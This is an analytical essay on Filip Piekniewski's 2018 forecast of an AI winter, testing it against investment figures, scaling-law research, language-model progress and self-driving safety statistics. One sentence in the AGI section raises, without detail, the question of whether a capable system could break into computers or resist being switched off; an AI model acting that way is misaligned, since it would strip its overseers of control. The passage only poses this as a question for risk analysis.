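# Filip Piekniewski's forecast of an AI winter and his criticism of deep learning

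## The 2018 forecast and what happened to AI funding

Filip Piekniewski is a Polish computer vision researcher who became widely known for one blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*, which he published on 28 May 2018. In it, he predicted that deep learning, the method behind most of that decade's advances in artificial intelligence, was heading for a collapse. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after the technology has failed to meet expectations.

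Piekniewski studied computer science in Toruń, took a doctorate at Warsaw University and in early 2010 joined Brain Corporation, a San Diego company that wanted to build brains for robots. In *Who am I?* he recalls being shocked that a robot could be taught so little about its surroundings. In 2015 a $1 million grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded his alternative, the Predictive Vision Model, but the group working on it dispersed when the money ran out. He had meanwhile started a blog, and its first post, *Introduction* (2016), offered the view of someone who applies machine learning to physical devices. He kept working in machine vision while he attacked the claims made for it. By June 2018, when he was a guest on Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter* (2018), he worked at Koh Young Research America, and by late 2019 he was at Accel Robotics, working on technology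 meant to replace cashiers.

### Deep learning and the earlier winters

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them gradually until the network's outputs fit the examples in the data. The method's breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network with about 60 million parameters, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into categories. Within about five years, its successors had left little room for improvement in the contest.

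AI had gone through two winters before 2018. In 1966 a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, more expensive and less accurate than human translation, and funding for it stopped, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. British agencies cut AI research after James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, and DARPA ended a large speech programme. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when cheap personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that most AI software ran on. Government agencies had paid for much of the earlier research, but in 2018 the money came largely from technology companies and venture capital funds, so a third winter would have to start with them cutting their spending.

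### The signs of decline

Two of Piekniewski's arguments in May 2018 were technical: deep learning did not improve in proportion to the computing power behind it, and self-driving cars were failing. The rest of his case concerned the mood of the field. He granted that nothing had changed on the surface. The main research conference was still oversubscribed, and companies still filled their press releases with AI. But he said prominent researchers had gone quieter. His example was Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu. Ng posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May.

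Piekniewski thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had produced nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, which Piekniewski saw as a symbolic step down. Other leading researchers were visiting officials in Canada and France to secure grants. Piekniewski inferred that Google and Facebook were losing interest in funding this kind of work, and he called these signs early evidence, "just the body language".

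Ng's tweeting rate and LeCun's new title were weak evidence of a coming winter. Ng's figure for 2018 covers 144 days, so it rests on about 38 tweets by one man. His rate also fell to 0.320 tweets a day in 2015, when the same method would have forecast a winter just before his busiest year. People also tweet less for reasons unrelated to their field. When Ng was quiet again in the spring of 2019, Piekniewski himself suggested, in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (2019), that a new baby might be the cause. LeCun's new title is as consistent with an ordinary reorganisation as with a retreat.

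Piekniewski later found better evidence. In *AI winter* (2018), an update from the end of October, he quoted François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning software Keras. Chollet thought that roughly a hundred times as many people worked on deep learning as in 2014, while progress was the slowest in five years. This was one informed person's impression, but it bears on whether investors would get what they had paid for. In May 2019, Piekniewski noted that the government of Ontario had reportedly cut its AI spending, including money for the Vector Institute, Geoffrey Hinton's research centre. He called this the first serious frostbite of the coming winter. Funding cuts were the right evidence to look for, but a single provincial budget is a small sample.

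### How the money was supposed to leave

In June 2018 Piekniewski followed the post with an addendum explaining how he expected the winter to come about. Investors had put enormous sums into AI, and the return they would eventually demand depended on those sums, not on present earnings. He accepted that deep learning had real uses in image search and speech recognition, but a technology can work and even make money while still ruining investors who paid for something much bigger.

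Piekniewski thought autonomous vehicles were the bigger factor. He called them the focal point of the investment and also the application least likely to materialise, since they make money only if nobody has to sit behind the wheel or supervise remotely. If they failed, he argued, investors would be scared away from AI in general. He wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car, and each AI start-up that quietly folded, would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI.

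Piekniewski called hype "a lagging indicator". People who had already invested needed buyers for their stakes before they could leave, so they would promote AI more loudly while trying to sell. New companies would lose seed financing, their first outside money, long before the public noticed anything. The winter would become official only when the buyers had run out.

The first part of this account is sound and applies to investment bubbles of every kind. The link between self-driving cars and the rest of AI is much weaker. A failed robotaxi would frighten the backers of a translation service only if investors treated AI as a single bet, and Piekniewski gave no figure for how much of the money went to self-driving cars.

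Taken literally, the halving claim is wrong. Ten halvings would leave about one investor in a thousand. In his updates, Piekniewski recorded the closure of three robotics companies, Rethink Robotics, Jibo and Anki, between the autumn of 2018 and May 2019. Those closures should have left one investor in eight, but global AI investment rose by 30 percent in 2019. He probably meant the halving as a vivid way to say that investors would quickly lose their nerve, but that did not happen in 2019 either.

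### Reception

The post drew nearly a quarter of a million views in its first five months, by Piekniewski's count, and prompted long arguments on Hacker News and Reddit. He said that outlets including Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC picked it up. VentureBeat (2018) republished the text with light edits, and Popular Science cited him as a critic who thought deep learning had slowed. Piekniewski regarded the post's popularity as almost a proof that something was going on behind the scenes. It shows that many people wanted to read about the question, which could be true whether or not an AI winter was coming.

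DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded, examined fears of an AI winter in its 2019 Halloween article *AI Winter Sets In*. It acknowledged the hype but found little sign that a winter was approaching. Venture funds had invested $9.3 billion in AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 percent more than in 2017. The article also said that AI was earning significant revenue and that research depended less than ever on government and institutional money.

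Piekniewski had already answered the point about revenue by saying that it should be measured against what investors expected. The point about who pays is harder for him to answer. By the article's figure, DeepMind had cost its parent company, Alphabet, $570 million, which Alphabet could cover from its other profits. An owner like that doesn't need to find a buyer, so the rush to sell that Piekniewski described need not begin. He had conceded this about Google's self-driving project, which he expected to run for another ten years on Google's money unless one of its cars killed somebody.

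### The forecast against the figures

Piekniewski did not say when the winter would come, beyond "perhaps sooner rather than later", and wrote that he had no idea how deep it would be, so testing his forecast requires a criterion from elsewhere. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) provides a usable one, a fall of at least 50 percent in annual global AI investment. Grunewald put the chance of that happening by 2030 at 5 percent.

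The longest consistent series on AI funding comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The series adds together private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Global corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
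| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

No year meets the criterion. Investment fell by 44 percent over two years, from its peak in 2021 to its trough in 2023, which would count as a winter if the threshold were 40 percent. More than half of that fall came from mergers and acquisitions, which dropped from $175.4 billion to $82.3 billion. Private investment, which includes venture capital, fell less steeply, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion. Even at the trough, total investment was two and a half times what it had been in 2018.

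The timing of this slump is the best support for Piekniewski's mechanism. In October 2022, midway through the slump, the Fortune editor Oreskovic (2022) announced a winter for the self-driving industry in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*. Cars and AI investment as a whole were in trouble together, much as the addendum suggests, although yearly totals cannot show that one caused the other. But the slump was not self-reinforcing. Total investment was growing again in 2024, and in 2025 it more than doubled. By then, investors had found another focal point, whatever share cars had held in 2018. Autonomous vehicles attracted about $7.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private investment, or 2.3 percent, while the category that contains AI models and infrastructure received $143.2 billion.

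No comparable total exists yet for 2026, but company results leave little doubt that investment is rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital expenditure (spending on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, bringing the total since January to more than $515 billion. Their plans for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, although Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. These sums are not directly comparable with Stanford HAI's, because they cover what four firms build for themselves and include some spending unrelated to AI. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a halving of AI investment.

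### Whether anything could refute it

Piekniewski updated his forecast several times, and the updates are easier to check than the original. In May 2019 he wrote that the AI bubble was bursting. That November, in *AI update, late 2019* (2019), he described the $1 billion that Microsoft had promised to OpenAI as fuel for a furnace, and presented DeepMind's losses as a preview of what investors in such companies could expect. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year around the start of 2026. That figure doesn't show that OpenAI was profitable, but when Piekniewski was mocking the company in 2019, its chief executive had admitted to having no idea how it would ever earn revenue. In April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Piekniewski's *DeflAition* (2020) opened with the expectation that the economic downturn would hit AI hard, but investment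 in AI more than doubled that year.

In May 2021, Piekniewski wrote in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021) that his prediction that the end of the self-driving dream would end the deep learning boom was taking longer to come true than he had expected. He was still "pretty convinced" that it would happen, and thought the hype was already deflating strongly. In the investment figures, 2021 was higher than any other year before 2025.

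After this many misses, a reader may suspect that nothing could count against the forecast. The idea that hype is a lagging indicator adds to the suspicion, because if enthusiasm fades last, continued enthusiasm is no evidence against a coming winter. Piekniewski went further and counted both silence and noise as signs of decline. In 2018 he pointed to the silence of well-known researchers. A year later he pointed to extravagant claims, on the grounds that those with the most to lose make the most noise in the last phase of a bubble. Both can be signs of decline only if some third observation would show that the field is healthy.

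In Piekniewski's addendum, hype lags behind funding for young companies, so counting those investments is a way to test his forecast. Stanford HAI recorded 4,464 private AI investments of under $50 million in 2025, up from 2,951 in 2024, and the number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71 percent to 3,499. If those numbers had fallen while press coverage stayed positive, he would have had a serious case. His claim that hype lags is defensible, but the forecast it was meant to protect fails on the evidence up to 2025. No evidence could refute his broader statement that a winter will come at some point, which he compared to predicting a stock market crash, but that statement would have been about as true in 2012 or 2016.

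A crash could still come. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five largest technology companies are spending more on AI than their operations bring in. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the same round of results, but by Piekniewski's reasoning strong demand is not enough, because every additional dollar of investment raises the return that investors will eventually want. The companies could once pay for AI out of their other profits, but they are reaching the limit of those profits, which weakens the best objection to his mechanism. Even so, a crash now would not make his timing right. If investment halved from its 2025 level, it would still be about $291 billion, more than three and a half times its level when he said an AI winter was on its way.

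## The claim that deep learning does not scale, and the rise of language models

The technical half of the 2018 post was about scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computing power. Investors had reason to pay for ever larger computers only if they produced better models. Piekniewski thought they had largely stopped doing so, and he cited as evidence an OpenAI chart that he believed was meant to prove the opposite.

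### The chart

Amodei and Hernandez (2018) of OpenAI had published the chart in *AI and Compute* twelve days before his post. They estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012, and found that the amount used for the largest ones had doubled about every three and a half months. AlphaGo Zero had taken some 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

Piekniewski went through the chart by type of system. The image classifiers VGG and ResNet had levelled off at around ten times AlexNet's computation. The later Xception had used far more and was only slightly better, so he put the limit for image classification at about 100 times AlexNet. Machine translation had used even more computation, and he thought Google's translations were still bad. DeepMind's game-playing programs were at the top of the chart, and much of their computation went into simulating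 the games they learned from. He concluded that extra computation helps little without at least ten times as much data, and that such data were "in practice only available in simulated game environments".

The chart could not support all of this, because it plotted computation against time and had no axis for ability. Piekniewski based his claim of a plateau on what he knew of ImageNet results. But he also wrote that AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet, and no amount of computation can produce a large gain on a test that is nearly solved, so the plateau may have occurred because the test left little room for improvement. He also asked whether models with 1,000 times AlexNet's parameters were 1,000 times as capable, which nobody can answer without a unit of capability.

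Piekniewski concludes that more computation is of little use unless data grow with it, and that nobody has that much data outside simulated games. The first claim has held up well, but the second was in doubt within two weeks.

### Ordinary text as training data

On 11 June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI released *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the first GPT. GPT was an early step towards the large language model (LLM), a large neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

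To train an image classifier, people have to label what each photograph contains. A language model can be trained without such labels because it learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text. Given the words "the dog chased the", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and training adjusts its parameters according to how much probability it gave to the word the author wrote. The process repeats for each word, so a novel of 100,000 words provides about 100,000 training examples.

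The first GPT had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. After a short second round of training on labelled examples, it beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 language tasks. Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had much the same basic design but 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. Piekniewski had asked whether a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results and had answered "Apparently not", but a similar increase in size did give qualitatively better results for text.

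The paper did not yet exist when Piekniewski wrote his post, but he was better placed than most to foresee the rise of language models. In the post, he proposed predicting the whole perceptual input as the solution to deep learning's problems. He had the idea that data can supply their own training targets, but he was applying it to video.

### What size and data are each worth

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind measured how much a model gains from size and how much from data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

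L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the penalties for limited parameters and data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

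The table applies the formula to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and then to larger versions. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D).

| Parameters | Tokens | Computation, relative to the first row | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 2.30 |
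| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 |
| 10 trillion | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2.24 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of parameters 100-fold lowers the loss from 2.58 to 2.30, and increasing the data 100-fold as well lowers it to 1.91. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of more data, because the second step takes another 100 times as much computation. But increasing both still lowers the loss more when the computation is equal, since using the whole 10,000-fold increase for parameters gives 2.24. With only 20 billion tokens, no number of parameters could bring the loss below about 2.23.

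Piekniewski's conditional claim fairly described what happens when developers enlarge a model without adding training data. Many developers had been doing something close to that. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as training Gopher.

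The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's figures and found that the published fit matched the data poorly. Their revised constants change the three losses in the example to 2.53, 2.24 and 1.96, which makes no important difference here.

The formula also supports his complaint that returns are not proportional, since each further hundredfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. But he missed that small, predictable gains are still worth pursuing if the data are available, as they were for text. That supply may not last much longer. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) projected in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

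### Progress up to 2026

Loss kept falling as the models grew. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The acceleration probably came from something besides scaling up the 2022 methods, such as better training methods, and in that narrow sense Piekniewski was right that size alone would not be enough. But he presented the need to "fiddle with specific architectures" as a sign of exhaustion, whereas progress has sped up.

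Mathematics tests whether models can do something new more directly than loss on code does. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. Within a day, the new proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

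Piekniewski was right that games are unusually good sources of data, but wrong to think that this advantage was confined to games of little practical use. In mathematics and programming, as in games, a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a language model that improved at both by producing many attempts and learning from the ones that passed automatic checks. Developers can generate this kind of practice almost without limit, much as AlphaGo Zero generated games.

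### Correlation and truth

By the time LLMs became famous, Piekniewski's objection had shifted from how much they could improve to what kind of thing they were learning. Earlier, he had mostly mocked them. For *The musings of a transformer* (November 2019), he fed parts of his articles to GPT-2 and published the output. The text drifts from Uber to small satellites to robots in art, and cites a supposedly seminal paper on telling cars from other objects. It ends with the claim that a network trained to understand language would produce gibberish, and that this has happened. GPT-2 wrote those lines, though they are easy to mistake for Piekniewski's verdict. In his own introduction, he only asks whether future historians would be impressed. The post is a fair example of what GPT-2 wrote over a full page, but one sample from one model is not evidence of how later models would perform.

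Piekniewski set out a proper argument in *Ai Reflections*, published on 9 April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. He thinks that deep learning finds correlations, or things that tend to occur together, and that nothing pushes it to find the mechanisms by which one thing affects another. Training rewards the best average fit over a whole dataset, so a single example that refutes the model's "theory" has little effect when all the others agree with it. A person, he says, can give up a lifelong belief because of one counterexample. The danger is that a model may be right for the wrong reasons and then fail without warning when conditions change.

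Piekniewski's comparison overstates how readily people change their minds. Six months later he complained that people generally settle on a belief and defend it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one contrary fact can change their minds. Researchers have tested his claim about networks in small cases where they know the true mechanism.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to match. Training for average fit alone had produced a working model of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen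 and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. Its performance fell sharply when they forced it to take detours, which is the kind of failure Piekniewski describes. Together the two experiments suggest that learning to predict can produce either a working model of the underlying mechanism or a brittle substitute, and that a high average score does not show which.

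Piekniewski also argued that LLMs can neither lie nor tell the truth, because their training objective concerns only the next probable word. The objective contains nothing about reality, he wrote, and "never will". In his view, LLMs produce coherent text, and invented facts are a result of that design. He allowed that true statements may be more common in writing than false ones, which would give a model a slight tendency toward the truth.

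This is an accurate account of the first stage of training, but it was already incomplete as an account of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described a further stage, in which people ranked a model's answers and training favoured the kind they preferred. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41 to 21 percent. Human approval is a poor stand-in for truth, but it is a different objective from predicting the next probable word. Rewarding a model for code that runs or a sum that comes out right is even further from next-word prediction. A proof that passes a check in Lean is valid however the model arrived at it, so at least in mathematics, being right for the wrong reasons no longer matters much.

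Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, had once reasoned in a similar way. In 2016 he told readers of his blog that deep learning was easy and that they should learn something harder. In March 2023, days before *Ai Reflections*, he explained in *We May Be Surprised Again* why he now took LLMs seriously. He wrote that theorists like him had underestimated deep learning because they studied what a type of model could represent and what its objective rewarded, but neglected how training selects among the many solutions that fit the data equally well. He thought the same neglect undermines confident claims about what next-word prediction can never produce, because an objective that doesn't require reasoning doesn't rule it out either. Huszár could say this without believing that LLMs reason. He only had to admit that a type of argument he trusted had failed once before. Piekniewski's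 scaling argument had also failed, but he made no such admission.

Piekniewski tried the models himself and reports that GPT failed almost all of his programming questions, that ChatGPT was terrible at mathematics and that GPT-4 was much better. He was "willing to bet" that hidden mathematical software explained the improvement. He gives neither the questions nor a score, so nobody can repeat the test. It was also uneven, because he counted wrong answers against the model but credited right ones to the hidden software. That explanation fails for later models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can run them with no other software attached and see that they can do mathematics.

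His best point in the post is that an average score treats all mistakes as equal, while in critical work one fatal mistake can outweigh many harmless ones. He noticed that AI had done best in visual effects, where an artist can repair a bad frame. It is sensible to expect AI to succeed where mistakes can be corrected, and that rule would also have predicted its success in programming, where tests catch many errors before they do harm.

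### AGI as a religion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. In *The Church of AGI* (21 October 2023), Piekniewski calls it a "magical idol", too poorly defined to discuss rationally. He says that the singularity, a hoped-for moment when technology starts to advance beyond human control, takes the place of the second coming, and that believers predict it by extending exponential trends far into the future, ignoring that such trends break. He grants that image recognition and translation have made real progress, and that many people use the results sensibly, as tools.

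Piekniewski is right that exponential trends break. *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used to train the largest models was growing more than tenfold a year. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, put the later rate at four to five times a year. Growth had slowed without stopping, and the models kept improving.

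He also says that predictions such as the end of radiology as a career all come from people who can cash in on them. Some of those predictions were plainly bad. But Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which does not look like an attempt to profit from it. Even people who do have a financial motive can be right, so the motive is only a reason to check their claims.

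Piekniewski criticizes fear of AI as well as enthusiasm for it. He had complained earlier on his blog that social media swing within minutes from unquestioning excitement to dystopia, and in *The Church of AGI* he writes that a vague idol suits everyone, because each person can have their own AGI to be scared of. He does take more immediate dangers seriously, namely that people may trust unreliable systems with critical decisions or abuse the technology as they have abused others. He doesn't examine any specific argument that a very capable system could escape human control. The vagueness of "AGI" doesn't refute such arguments, because one can ask whether a system can break into computers or resist being switched off without deciding whether it counts as AGI.

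### The bee and the late 2040s

In *Singularity missed*, published on 13 November 2024, Piekniewski disputed a well-known chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The chart shows how much computing power $1,000 will buy and marks the points at which it equals the brain of an insect, a mouse and a human. It puts the insect in 2001. Piekniewski argued that a bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar ground, find the right kind of flower and return to the hive without GPS. A drone with those abilities could carry a grenade to an enemy target of its own choosing and come back, but the drones in Ukraine were flown by remote control. He concluded that Kurzweil's forecast was at least 23 years too early. Even if an insect brain arrived in 2024, which he did not expect, he put human-like intelligence no earlier than the late 2040s.

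The bee is a good test because it replaces a vague claim of equivalence with a specific task. The description of the drones was slightly out of date. Two weeks earlier, Reuters (2024) had reported in *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets* that some could steer themselves over the last stretch once a pilot had picked the target. That is still far short of a bee's round trip. Armies also have reasons to keep a person in control that are unrelated to the software's abilities.

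The step from the bee to the human being is a bigger difficulty. Kurzweil's chart shows the price of computation, so the lack of a program that matches a bee does not show that the hardware came late. Adding 23 years to every later date also assumes that machines must acquire abilities in the order in which evolution did. Piekniewski had good reason to doubt this, because in 2018 he had cited Moravec's paradox, which holds that perception and movement, easy for people, are harder for machines than tasks such as chess. If the paradox holds, machines may well match a mathematician before they match a bee, and the lack of a machine bee is very little evidence of when other abilities will arrive.

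*Singularity missed* is the newest post on his blog. He has published nothing there in 2025 or 2026 about the language models released since, so it is unknown whether they have changed his mind.

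## Self-driving cars as the test case

Moravec's paradox is also why Piekniewski cared more about cars than about board games. In 2018 he said that driving depends on skills people use but can't explain, such as judging speed or guessing where a pedestrian will step next. Evolution had honed these skills long before there were roads. He argued that because people can't easily put them into words, engineers don't measure them and so don't train machines to have them. Partial success in driving is also worth little, since a robotaxi that needs a human minder doesn't save any wages.

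In *Autonomous car safety myths and facts*, Piekniewski (2017) accepted that driverless cars might one day be safer than human drivers, but thought they would "not get here anytime soon".

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel. In a preliminary report that May, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

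Piekniewski called the crash by far the biggest pin to puncture the AI bubble. He was struck that the system had spent "long seconds" trying to identify what was in front of it, when the only logical thing to do was to avoid it. He wrote that a human driver brakes or swerves on reflex, and only afterwards explains that there was a cyclist.

The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, largely supports his account of the software. According to the report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognized that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact.

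Even then the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, because false alarms had been making the cars brake, and by the end of that second it was too late. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and the factory system prevented it in 17 of them. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes.

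The factory braking is a problem for Piekniewski's larger argument. It had the reflex he found missing, and a car company was already selling it, so avoiding Herzberg did not require a new kind of AI. Avoiding every unidentified object is also harder than he made it sound, because a car that stops for drifting steam or a plastic bag risks being hit from behind. Uber's delay was a bad way to handle that problem. The crash is weak evidence about the limits of deep learning, though it is strong evidence that Uber was careless in testing an immature system.

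### Counting disengagements

For wider evidence, Piekniewski used the annual reports California requires from companies testing self-driving cars on its roads. They list the miles driven and the disengagements, when a test car hands control back to a human or the human takes over. California counts a disengagement only when the technology fails or safety requires the driver to take control immediately.

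In 2016 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. BMW averaged 638 miles per disengagement and Ford 196. Piekniewski explained that the gap was partly due to different definitions. Most companies reported every time a driver grabbed the wheel, whereas Waymo simulated what would have happened next and reported only the dangerous cases. By Waymo's own count, 9 of the 124 would have ended in a collision, or one every 70,652 miles.

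He then estimated deaths, assuming that one disengagement in a hundred at the other companies would have caused a crash, and that one crash in ten at any company would have killed somebody. That gave a death every 17,600 to 706,520 miles, compared with one every 100 to 200 million miles for human drivers. He concluded that self-driving cars were 100 to 10,000 times less safe than people. He considered his assumptions generous to the cars, but fewer than one in a hundred police-recorded crashes in America are fatal, so the one-in-ten figure probably exaggerated the danger at least tenfold.

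His assumptions also became harsher. Piekniewski (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, thought it "very optimistic" to assume that only one in ten of Waymo's disengagements would have caused a crash. Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, assumed a share of one in three, with one in thirty ending in a death. The table applies each year's share to Waymo's results, using the 2017 mileage in AutoConnectedCar's *2,304 Disengagement DMV Reports Mean California Self-Driving Cars Are not Safe* (2018) and the 2018 rate that Waymo (2019) announced.

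| Year of driving | Miles per disengagement | Assumed share ending in a crash | Implied miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | 9 in 124 | 70,652 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1 in 10 | about 56,000 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 1 in 3 | about 33,000 |

Waymo's cars went twice as far between disengagements in 2018 as in 2016, yet by this method they had become twice as likely to crash. That increase comes entirely from the change in the assumed share, for which he had no new evidence. With the 2016 share, he would have estimated one crash every 152,000 miles for 2018. He did tell readers that he had chosen the shares himself and that they could choose others.

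In the 2018 update, Piekniewski also wrote that progress appeared to be levelling off, though he admitted that the trend rested on one or two data points. Waymo's disengagement rate then fell by half. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, Piekniewski (2020) again saw a plateau, and added that even if the earlier trend continued, nobody should expect a safely deployable car within ten years.

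Piekniewski was right in May 2018 that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a disengagement. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog listed 105 disengagements in 505 miles, or one every 4.8 miles. He used the figure against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands, and doubted that anybody on Earth still believed in it. But 505 miles in two cars is a very small sample. The next year he left Delphi, which had no disengagements, out of his chart because it had driven less than 300 miles. Tesla adopted end-to-end learning for its driving software in 2024.

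Piekniewski acknowledged that the data were poor. A company could improve its rate by driving repeatedly on an easy road or by doing its difficult testing in another state. Apple reported about one disengagement per mile until it changed its definition in mid-2018, after which it reported 28 in about 56,000 miles. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) likewise called disengagements a "messy statistic", and the California DMV, which collects the reports, warned against using them to compare companies. For example, Piekniewski ranked Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, second to Waymo, but according to Consumer Watchdog, Cruise's cars drove 26 percent of the miles in the 2017 reports and had 21 of the 27 crashes. By 2020 Piekniewski considered the numbers "very close to meaningless", which would mean that they could not support his estimates of danger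 either.

### What mileage can prove

There is a mathematical reason to distrust safety claims based on test miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves. Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than r, this probability must be at most 5 percent, which requires

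n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. RAND estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Smith (2018) shared both figures with other safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, four days after the Uber crash. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

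Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate, about two people would die over that distance, so even a record without deaths would give only 89 percent confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. There has been at least one death. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault.

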